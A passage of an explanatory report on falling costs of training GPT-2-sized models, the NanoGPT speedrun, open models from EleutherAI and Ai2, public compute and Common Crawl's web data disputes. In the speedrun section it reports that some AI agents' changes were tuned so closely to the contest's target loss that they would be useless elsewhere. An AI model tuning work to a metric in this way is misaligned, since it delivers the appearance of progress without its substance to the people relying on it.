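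Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about ten. Google's TPU board offered 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, while Gundlach puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion for $3.44. Another factor of three comes from doing fewer operations. OpenAI probably trained on about 10 billion tokens ten times, whereas Karpathy trained on about 30 billion once. Gundlach thinks how developers used their data mattered more than its quality, since a model learns less from a tenth pass over a page than from a new page.

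Dividing $50,000 by ten and then by three leaves $1,667, which is 2.5 times what Karpathy paid. This remaining factor covers everything else, mainly software that keeps the chips busier. Gundlach puts it at 2.25, and starting from $43,000 would make it 2.1. The estimate is uncertain, because Gundlach allows that the prices and the number of passes through the data could be wrong by a factor of four. If OpenAI made twenty passes, the remaining factor falls to 1.2.

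The hardware factor is also probably too high. Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion applies only when half the numbers in each matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, which is not true of ordinary training. The H100's normal 16-bit rating is half that, so the hardware factor would be about 5.5 and the remainder about 4.5.

The same method works for the period after 2024, when Karpathy's cost fell from $672 to $73.

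| Source of the saving | 2019 to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chip time | 5.5× to 10× | 1.2× |
| Fewer operations | 3× | 6.5× |
| Everything else | 2× to 4.5× | 1.2× |
| Total | 64× to 74× | 9× |

The second column is approximate, partly because Karpathy judged the 2024 model on one test and the 2026 model on all 22. But the main source of savings clearly changed. Both models were trained on the same type of chip at nearly the same rent, so almost all of the later saving came from training a smaller network on less text with better methods.

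The cost of matching GPT-2 roughly halved each year until mid-2024, then fell about fourfold a year. One likely reason is that public contests began in 2024, and few people had reason to make a GPT-2-sized model cheaper before then.

### Estimates of yearly progress

The 590-fold fall in cost over seven years averages 2.5-fold a year from all causes together. METR reports that Gundlach and the other analyst, Parker Whitfill, both find that better algorithms alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Including better data and better use of it raises Gundlach's figure to about 2.2.

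Their totals, at about 75-fold for Gundlach and 707-fold for Whitfill, are further apart but measure different things. Gundlach's figure is a fall in cost, while Whitfill estimates how much faster training would be on the same hardware, including gains from lower-precision numbers and faster GPU routines.

All of these rates are far below Epoch AI's best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. Part of the gap may come from GPT-2's small size, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the most important changes help more as compute grows. The paper's results imply that the compute needed falls only about 1.6-fold a year for models trained with 10^18 operations. Epoch's figure also covers abilities that depend on post-training and costly specialist data, neither of which matters much for GPT-2.

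At a rate of 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is five years behind, compared with the 20 months that Epoch's best guesses imply.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The researcher Keller Jordan founded the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Entrants use eight H100s and a fixed set of FineWeb text, and must bring the model's loss down to 3.28, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. They can change almost everything else about the training, and each record-holder publishes the code, so the next entrant can start from it.

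Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR classified where the idea behind each record came from, with the help of an AI model.

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that made training 30% faster |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | Shortcuts between distant layers, borrowed from image networks |
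| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | Muon, a new rule for updating weights |

The factors multiply, so their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. Imported ideas account for a little over half of the gain and inventions for about a seventh. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, but after January 2025, when most of the published tricks were already in use, a third of the records did.

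People with modest means can enter the contest. According to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three Yale students set a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026 as part of a course, using GPUs that their teachers arranged. After dozens of failed experiments, they saved 0.6 seconds by changing one part of the network.

Labour was the larger cost. METR (2026) estimates that the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Two prolific contributors said they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR's total rests on those two interviews and an AI model's reading of the code, and it excludes the research behind the imported ideas. It could easily be too low. But it shows how much the $73 cost of Karpathy's run leaves out, because the run drew on years of other people's work that he could copy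 for free.

### What AI agents have added

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR rates the ideas in these records as shallow to moderate, though recent human records are much the same. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

METR then tested agents working alone, each with up to $10,000 for computing and model use. The best two, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, started from a March 2026 record and made training 1.5% and 1% faster, equal to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rest were tuned so closely to the target loss that they would be useless elsewhere.

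Results from other groups suggest that agents are improving quickly. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the company Recursive reports using an automated research system to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. A separate track allows changes only to the update rule and related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents beat the human best of 2,990 steps, and one of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930. Together they needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. At $3 an hour, that would cost $42,000, about as much as OpenAI's original GPT-2 run.

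Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a harder test from August 2026, in which 18 models worked without internet access. The agents started from a version that took 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the stronger ones did better by repeating borderline experiments and returning to ideas that had failed earlier. METR's human contributors described this kind of persistence as most of their work, so automating it could matter even without new inventions.

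The largest single jump came in October 2026. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) reports cutting the main record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method retrieves hints based on short sequences of tokens and gives them to the network. Training is now about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

### Which improvements work on larger models

A trick that saves seconds when training a 124-million-parameter model may not help with a large one. For example, Brunborg's hints may greatly reduce how much a small network has to memorise, but a large network could memorise the same material easily. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the contest would work in real training runs.

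Karpathy ran into the problem even between small models. Some speedrun tricks failed in nanochat, which trains a larger network. He had chosen the number of tokens per step on a 12-layer model, but the 26-layer version needed twice as many. Another setting also had a different best value at the larger size, and he concluded that such tuning has to be checked on the model it is meant for. But the AI agent behind the 9 March record had worked only on a 12-layer model, and its changes also worked on 24 layers. nanochat now accepts a change only if it works across a range of model sizes.

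Muon is the best evidence that a contest idea can go much further. Most training methods adjust each weight separately. Muon treats the proposed changes to a whole matrix of weights as a set of directions, some much stronger than others, and makes their strengths nearly equal, so that the network also learns from the weak ones. It does this by repeatedly applying a formula to the matrix, which has the following effect on each strength *x*:

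x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Two directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.1 have strengths of 0.70 and 0.71 after five rounds. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, so the extra work takes little time.

Jordan's contest adopted Muon for its third record. Two Chinese companies have since used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. A method that anyone could test on a rented machine has thus helped train some of the largest open-weight models. The code is public, so the leading laboratories can use it too.

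## EleutherAI and Ai2: open models trained on donated computers

A hobbyist can afford to train a model like GPT-2. GPT-3 took about 7,000 times as much compute as Karpathy's January 2026 run, so groups without a large company's budget have had to find someone to lend or give them processors. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed online in July 2020, borrowed processors from Google and a small cloud company. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has relied on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's fortune and, more recently, on support from Nvidia and the US government. Both publish their data and code along with their models.

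### A volunteer copy of GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its weights or training text. EleutherAI's founders wanted a version that anyone could use and study. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. They worked on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where anyone could read the discussions or join a project.

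The group first built a training dataset, the Pile, which it released at the end of 2020. It contains 825 gibibytes (nearly 900 gigabytes) of text from 22 sources. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the Pile adds medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron to the kinds of source used for GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, confirmed privately to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, on the Pile.

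Part of the Pile came from Bibliotik, a pirate library. The site hosting those books removed them in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. EleutherAI and its partners have since built the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed.

EleutherAI first used processors from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends them to researchers for free. It trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on these TPUs using 402 billion tokens. GPT-J came out in June 2021 and did about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size.

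GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, followed in February 2022. CoreWeave, then a little-known cloud company, provided 12 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the model takes 320 gigabytes, which would fill one server's GPU memory and leave no room for intermediate results. EleutherAI split the model across each server's eight GPUs, ran twelve copies, and freed memory by dividing the optimizer's running averages among the copies. Its code built on PyTorch, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, so most of the difficult software was free.

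The run covered 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens. It took 5.7×10^22 operations, 18% of GPT-3's training compute. Each of the 96 GPUs sustained 117 trillion operations a second, which implies 58 days of computing. At the same speed, they would have needed almost 11 months to train a copy of GPT-3.

Developers normally try several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. EleutherAI's volunteers didn't have enough compute to do that at full scale, so they picked a value between the ones OpenAI had published for models of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They also found a mistake in how their code rescaled the numbers entering each layer, but by then it was too late to restart training. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake had done no harm.

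Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX with a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX did better on 22 and worse on four, with no clear difference on the other six. It came fairly close to GPT-3 on some tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got about 72% right and GPT-3 about 75%. Anyone could download the weights and run the model on two high-end gaming graphics cards.

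Phang and colleagues write that volunteers often lost interest halfway through a project or delivered their part late. Because the discussions were public, better-funded laboratories could also take an idea and finish it first.

### When others caught up with GPT-3

EleutherAI was one of many groups trying to match GPT-3. Ben Cottier tracked them for *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicts text token by token, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10^23 operations to train on a suitable amount of text. That threshold is about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-NeoX's training compute was 57% of the threshold, and Cottier classed the model as a failed attempt.

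DeepMind was the first to do better than GPT-3. It had its Gopher model by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not announce it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after OpenAI's paper, was the first model to match GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could obtain. Cottier used a loose standard for a match, allowing a difference of about 2% on a few benchmarks. Meta gave the full-size weights only to researchers who applied for them.

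Two months after OPT-175B, an international project called BigScience released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. The French government gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size trained on donated computing time, and anyone could download it.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Supplier of the processors |
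|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 5% | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 18% | CoreWeave |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 100% | Meta, for its own use |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 123% | French government |

Before OPT-175B, developers mostly got a GPT-3-like model by making small changes to published methods and training their own, which they kept private. Afterwards, most people who wanted one could download it. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) names access to compute, which depends largely on money, as the main obstacle to training such a model, followed by engineering skill. Cottier also credits free training software, the publicity around GPT-3, published methods and sponsored compute with helping later developers catch up faster.

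EleutherAI's experience fits this ranking. The group had free software, OpenAI's published settings and a dataset good enough for a commercial rival, but still reached only a ninth of GPT-3's size. However, the ranking is one researcher's judgement, based on nine models including GPT-3 itself. Gopher stayed secret for a year, so Cottier may also have missed models whose owners never announced them.

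### Keeping a thousand GPUs running

Engineering skill is hard to measure, but the logbook Meta released with OPT-175B is an unusually frank record of it. Meta's engineers noted what went wrong from day to day as they trained the model on 992 A100s. They estimated that training would take about 33 days without interruptions, but it took about two months.

Most of the interruptions came from broken hardware. In this kind of training, all the GPUs exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip stops the whole job. Meta's 992 GPUs filled 124 servers. If each server failed only once every four months, the job would still stop about once a day. In its paper on the model, Meta reported at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware, and its engineers replaced more than 100 machines. Getting a replacement from the cloud provider could take hours, and it was often the same faulty machine they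 had just returned. The team wrote its own programs to test GPU memory and network links and to restart the job automatically.

The other problem was mathematical. The model's error, which should fall steadily, sometimes shot up and stayed up. The engineers then went back to a copy saved before the jump, lowered the learning rate and continued, which sometimes worked. They also tried a simpler rule for updating the weights, but progress stalled and they changed back. They had no theory for choosing a remedy, and every wrong guess wasted hours on almost a thousand GPUs.

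Some of this knowledge is now free to download, because Ai2 publishes its training software. With mature software, training went much more smoothly for Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model. Each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second when running normally, so the main stage of training, on 5.5 trillion tokens, would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours without interruptions. Ai2 used about 977,000. It therefore lost a fifth of its GPU time to crashes and slowdowns, compared with nearly half for Meta in 2021 and 2022, though part of the improvement may come from more reliable machines. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, a redesigned version of the software for large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

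### Olmo, a model with its full recipe

Few developers publish as much as Ai2. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 50 best models on a coding benchmark in October 2025 had open training data, and both were versions of the same model. Ai2 even releases its training logs and the copies of a model saved during training.

Ai2's largest recent language model is Olmo 3, from November 2025, with 32 billion parameters. Its training text includes web pages, code and scientific papers that Ai2 extracted from PDF files. The main stage of training took about 10^24 operations, more than three times GPT-3's total. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as maths and code problems and one on long documents.

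Cost figures for large models usually count only the GPU-hours of the final run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the time from the start of training to the finished model, which was 56 days on 1,024 H100s. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took nine, during which the team repeated each step with different settings. The total is $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and would be $4.1 million at the late-2026 price of about $3. The team then did another 21 days of post-training on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. That adds about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

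Even this wider count leaves out most of the experiments. The team worked out its methods on models of seven billion parameters or fewer before starting the large one. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that share held for Olmo 3, the whole project would have used about $15 million of compute.

The table compares Olmo 3.1 Think with open-weight models of similar size from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma), and with two larger fully open models, K2-V2 from a university in Abu Dhabi and Apertus from Switzerland. Ettinger and colleagues measured the scores, which are percentages.

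| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | Qwen 3, 32B | Gemma 3, 27B | K2-V2, 70B | Apertus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 78.4 | 9.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 57.7 | 26.0 |

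Olmo 3 does better than Qwen 3 at competition maths and following instructions, but worse at programming and science. Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen 3. This is a strong result for a non-profit, but Qwen 3 was already seven months old when Olmo 3 came out, and Chinese companies had released much larger open-weight models by then.

Olmo also learned partly from its competitor, Qwen. One stage of post-training trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. For many pairs, Ai2 took the better answer from Qwen 3 32B and the worse one from a tiny Qwen model. Commercial OpenAI models judged or wrote some of the other answers for the non-reasoning version. Because some of Olmo's ability came from other models' answers, a method called distillation, its scores don't cleanly measure what a developer can achieve with human-written public data.

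The newest models in the line are much smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, built for researchers with little hardware. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight B300s, a recent Nvidia accelerator. Training the largest takes about a week on 16 such servers, or 21,500 chip-hours. At an assumed $6 per chip-hour, twice the rate for an H100, the smallest would cost about $1,150 and the largest about $130,000. The largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's own benchmarks. SmolLM3 3B, an open model of similar size trained on more than twice as many tokens, averages 56.7.

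### Who pays for Olmo

Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. In 2025 the institute won $152 million over five years for open AI models for science, with $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation. This money paid for a cluster of B300 chips, which came into use in May 2026. Ai2 probably trained Olmicro on this cluster, since it gives the training times for B300s.

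Access to hardware can determine how large a model becomes. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, one of Olmo's developers writes that the team had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025. It came out months later, partly because the team took "the slim chance to train a bigger model".

Ai2 has found it harder to keep people than chips. By May 2026 at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team and the former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Ai2's main backer had also stopped giving it an overall annual budget and begun to consider individual proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that this change had contributed to the departures. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and the board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that this is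 "really hard to do" inside a non-profit. The board had to ask whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions a year was a good use of charitable money.

### Apertus and other publicly funded models

Switzerland's Apertus was trained with more compute than Olmo 3. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s in the Alps supercomputer. The run took about six million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour that would cost $18 million, though the state had already paid for Alps.

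Apertus nevertheless scores far below Olmo in the table. Much of that gap comes from post-training, because Apertus doesn't reason step by step before answering. A fairer comparison, before post-training, shows a smaller but still clear gap. Olmo averages 61.9 on maths and 39.7 on code, while Apertus averages 39.7 and 23.3, even though Olmo used about a sixth of the training compute. So at this scale the choice of data and methods can outweigh a large difference in compute.

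The Swiss team also had goals that Ai2's benchmarks, which are mostly in English, don't measure. About 40% of the team's training text is in languages other than English, and the text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. The team also removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI training, even when an archive had copied the pages before the opt-out.

A government that mainly wants a model for its own languages can adapt an existing one for much less. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on another 200 billion tokens to improve its performance in South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for the project, which would cost some $230,000 at $3 an hour. The price is low because Meta paid for the original training, but Singapore can't inspect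 the data Meta used.

### How little compute universities have

National projects on this scale are rare, and most academics work with far less computing power. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only 10% could use H100s, then the standard chip at leading companies. On four H100s, the 56-day Olmo 3 project would take about 39 years. The sample is small, and researchers short of compute may have been more likely to answer, but the gap to the leading companies is so wide that a better sample would hardly change the result.

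Careful work lets researchers do more with small clusters. The Brown team showed that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, in 18 days. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the newer run used less than 40% of the GPU time. Ai2 designed Olmicro for people with similarly small clusters.

Governments have tried to fill the gap with shared computers. In January 2024 the NSF opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US researchers time on government supercomputers and credits for commercial clouds and models. Successful applicants get a fixed allocation for their project, which suits experiments and small models better than months of training on a thousand GPUs. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build the full version. Anthropic spent nearly four times that on compute and infrastructure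 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Britain has concentrated more of its computing in one machine, Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 GH200s, more than the Swiss team used for Apertus.

### Does the donor stay in control?

Supporters of public and donated compute argue that it does more good per GPU-hour than private compute. When a company tries a method that fails, outsiders don't learn from it, and the next company repeats the experiment. If exploration takes up to 82% of the effort, as Ai2 estimates, publishing its results could save other developers more effort than publishing the final model. Open training data also allows research that weights alone don't. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning skills came from. EleutherAI is the clearest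 evidence that donated compute widens access, since most of its founding members would not have had a thousandth of the compute they needed without Google and CoreWeave.

Critics reply that whoever owns the processors still makes the important decisions. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two US research groups, objected to the NAIRR plan in 2021 because they thought a public resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was meant to balance. The pilot did rely on such companies, with Nvidia promising $30 million in computing and software and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers who learn one company's platform are likely to stay with it when the free credits run out. Even research on the gap between universities and industry can depend on industry's help. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, a study of which AI models half a million papers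 used, received funding from Microsoft and research credits from OpenAI.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) also lists two charitable foundations among its funders, and taking a company's money doesn't show that the company influenced the results. Donors seem to have had a narrower form of control over EleutherAI and Ai2. They determined how many chips the groups had, and therefore how large their models could be, and they can decide whether to pay for the next one. They did not stop the groups from publishing weights, data or code, and EleutherAI openly disagreed with the view, common among large developers at the time, that models like its own were too dangerous to release.

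When a team trains on a public supercomputer, the donor is the state instead of a company. The state decides who gets time on the machine, and public institutions have their own priorities, as the Swiss team's attention to minority languages and website owners' wishes shows. Releasing a model's data, code and saved checkpoints limits what any funder can take back later. Other developers can still use those from Olmo 3, although much of the team that made them now works for Microsoft.

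## Common Crawl: how public web data is made and who is restricting it

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies web pages and lets anyone download the copies. It supplied most of GPT-3's training text, part of EleutherAI's Pile and all of FineWeb-Edu, the dataset behind Karpathy's $73 model. Gil Elbaz, who had co-founded a company that Google bought, started Common Crawl in 2007 for researchers who couldn't afford their own crawler, a program that automatically visits and saves web pages. It has about 18 staff and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, which Amazon hosts for free. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

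Each monthly crawl is a sample of the web. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.1 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The crawler, CCBot, prioritises sites that are a few links away from the rest of the web, so it visits a well-connected newspaper before an obscure blog.

### From web pages to training text

A saved page consists mostly of code, menus and adverts. The raw files of the June 2026 crawl take up 82.7 tebibytes compressed, and the text alone takes up 5.7. Much of that text is still useless for training, and companies usually keep how they clean it secret. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes every step in turning 96 crawls into FineWeb, a free English dataset from the company Hugging Face.

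The FineWeb team tested each step by training small models that differed only in their data, then comparing their average scores on eight benchmarks. They trained more than 70 models, using an estimated 80,000 H100 hours, which would cost $240,000 at $3 an hour. Developers who download FineWeb benefit from that work for free.

| Stage | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, language filter and basic quality rules | 36 trillion |
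| Removal of duplicates within each crawl | 20 trillion |
| Further rules on layout and repetition | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Selection by educational value | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found too many leftover menus in them. They instead extracted text from the raw pages with a free program, trafilatura, and models trained on that text were clearly better. They then dropped adult sites on a blocklist, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and discarded pages with too much repetition.

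Removing duplicates is harder, because two copies of an article often have different headers or small edits, and nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair. The team used a shortcut called MinHash. A program splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words, turns every sequence into a number with a fixed formula and keeps only the smallest number. Two pages will have the same smallest number with probability *s*, where *s* is the share of their combined sequences that appears in both. The team did this with 112 formulas in 14 groups of eight, and called two pages duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The probability of that is

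1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For pages that share three-quarters of their sequences, it is 77%. For pages that share half, it is only 5%.

The team first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, which left four trillion tokens and barely improved the models. In a crawl from 2013, this deleted about 90% of the text because it also appeared in later crawls. The remaining 10% had more adverts and meaningless lists of keywords than the deleted text, since pages that stay online for years are often good. Removing duplicates separately within each crawl kept 20 trillion tokens and gave much better results.

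The team then applied simple rules, some of them from C4, a dataset that Google built from a single crawl in 2019. To find new rules, the team compared the good and bad versions of the 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics. One new rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Three such rules removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

For FineWeb-Edu, the team asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running such a large model on the whole dataset would have been very expensive, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings and kept pages the classifier scored at least 3. Classifying 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours, or about $18,000 at $3 an hour.

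Penedo and colleagues then trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The educational text raised the score on MMLU, the four-option exam, from 33% to 37%, so the margin over guessing grew by half. It also raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Choosing better pages also saved compute. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the model trained on the next best public dataset needed about 300 billion.

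These gains come with a bias towards textbook subjects. The classifier favours history and education over business, entertainment and travel, and the resulting model is worse at predicting Reddit posts than one trained on plain FineWeb. A stricter cut-off would also have lowered scores on tests of everyday common sense.

### The *Consent in Crisis* audit

Website owners tell crawlers what they may copy in a small file called robots.txt, a convention from the 1990s. Owners can use it to ask a particular crawler, such as CCBot or OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away from some or all of the site, but compliance is voluntary. They can also forbid copying in their terms of service, which may be legally enforceable, but most crawlers can't read them.

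In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, measured how these restrictions had changed. The researchers started from three public datasets made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Ai2's Dolma). They took the 2,000 web domains that contributed the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 in total, and another 10,000 at random from those in all three. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages to get monthly versions of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024.

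In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study. By April 2024, 5% to 7% did. In a year, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest domains, and from 3% to nearly 45% among news sites. Terms of service placed some restriction on a larger share of the data overall, 45% to 55% of all tokens.

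The study's best-known figure is that 28% of the text from C4's most important sources is now restricted. This overstates what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only OpenAI. The rates for individual crawlers on the same C4 domains are lower.

| Crawler | Share of tokens from sites that block it, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
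| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Google's AI crawler | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

Some of this variation is accidental. Site owners have to list each crawler by name, and many know only the famous ones. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites tried to block Anthropic under names the company doesn't use, which left its real crawler unblocked. Many sites whose terms forbid crawling have no robots.txt.

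### Blocking since 2024

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Its servers refuse to send the page, so the block works even if a crawler ignores robots.txt. An audit of robots.txt files would miss these blocks. The block can also take effect without the owner choosing it. Mohanadasan (2026), in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, warns site owners that their delivery network may be turning CCBot away without telling them. Some businesses want to be in the archive so that chatbots will have information about their products.

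News publishers have gone furthest in restricting access. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that CCBot is now among the crawlers they block most often. Some publishers have also added contracts to their website terms that allow copying only for search engines. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that they plan to bill AI companies that ignore the terms and sue those that don't pay.

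The archive has become slightly smaller, though the cause isn't clear. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.29 billion pages from 45.2 million hosts. By June 2026, the number of hosts had fallen by 10% and the amount of extracted text by 15%. Blocking may have contributed, but CCBot's choice of pages also changes from month to month, and the August 2026 archive was a little larger than June's.

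### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

In a November 2025 *Atlantic* article quoted in *A Profile of Common Crawl*, the journalist Alex Reisner accused Common Crawl of giving AI companies "a back door" to paywalled news articles and appearing to lie to publishers about it. The *New York Times* had asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles from the archive, which held at least 16 million of them. A *Times* spokesperson later said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner still found many of the articles in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

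Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), denied both charges in *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that CCBot doesn't log in to websites or go behind paywalls, and that it obeys robots.txt. After a removal request, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. But it can't edit the old archive files without breaking their integrity.

The two accounts of the paywalls can be reconciled. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor, along with a script that hides the text from people who haven't paid. CCBot saves the page without running the script, so it can collect a paywalled article without logging in or bypassing anything.

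Skrenta's explanation supports much of what Reisner found about removal. A removed article may not appear in a search of the index, but people who download the complete files still get it. Whether Common Crawl misled publishers depends on what it told each of them. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected articles and delete those it already had. More than 900 news sites appear under a single entry in Common Crawl's public list of opt-outs.

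### Copyright and disclosure rules

In the United States, most disputes about training data depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier made something new from the work and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

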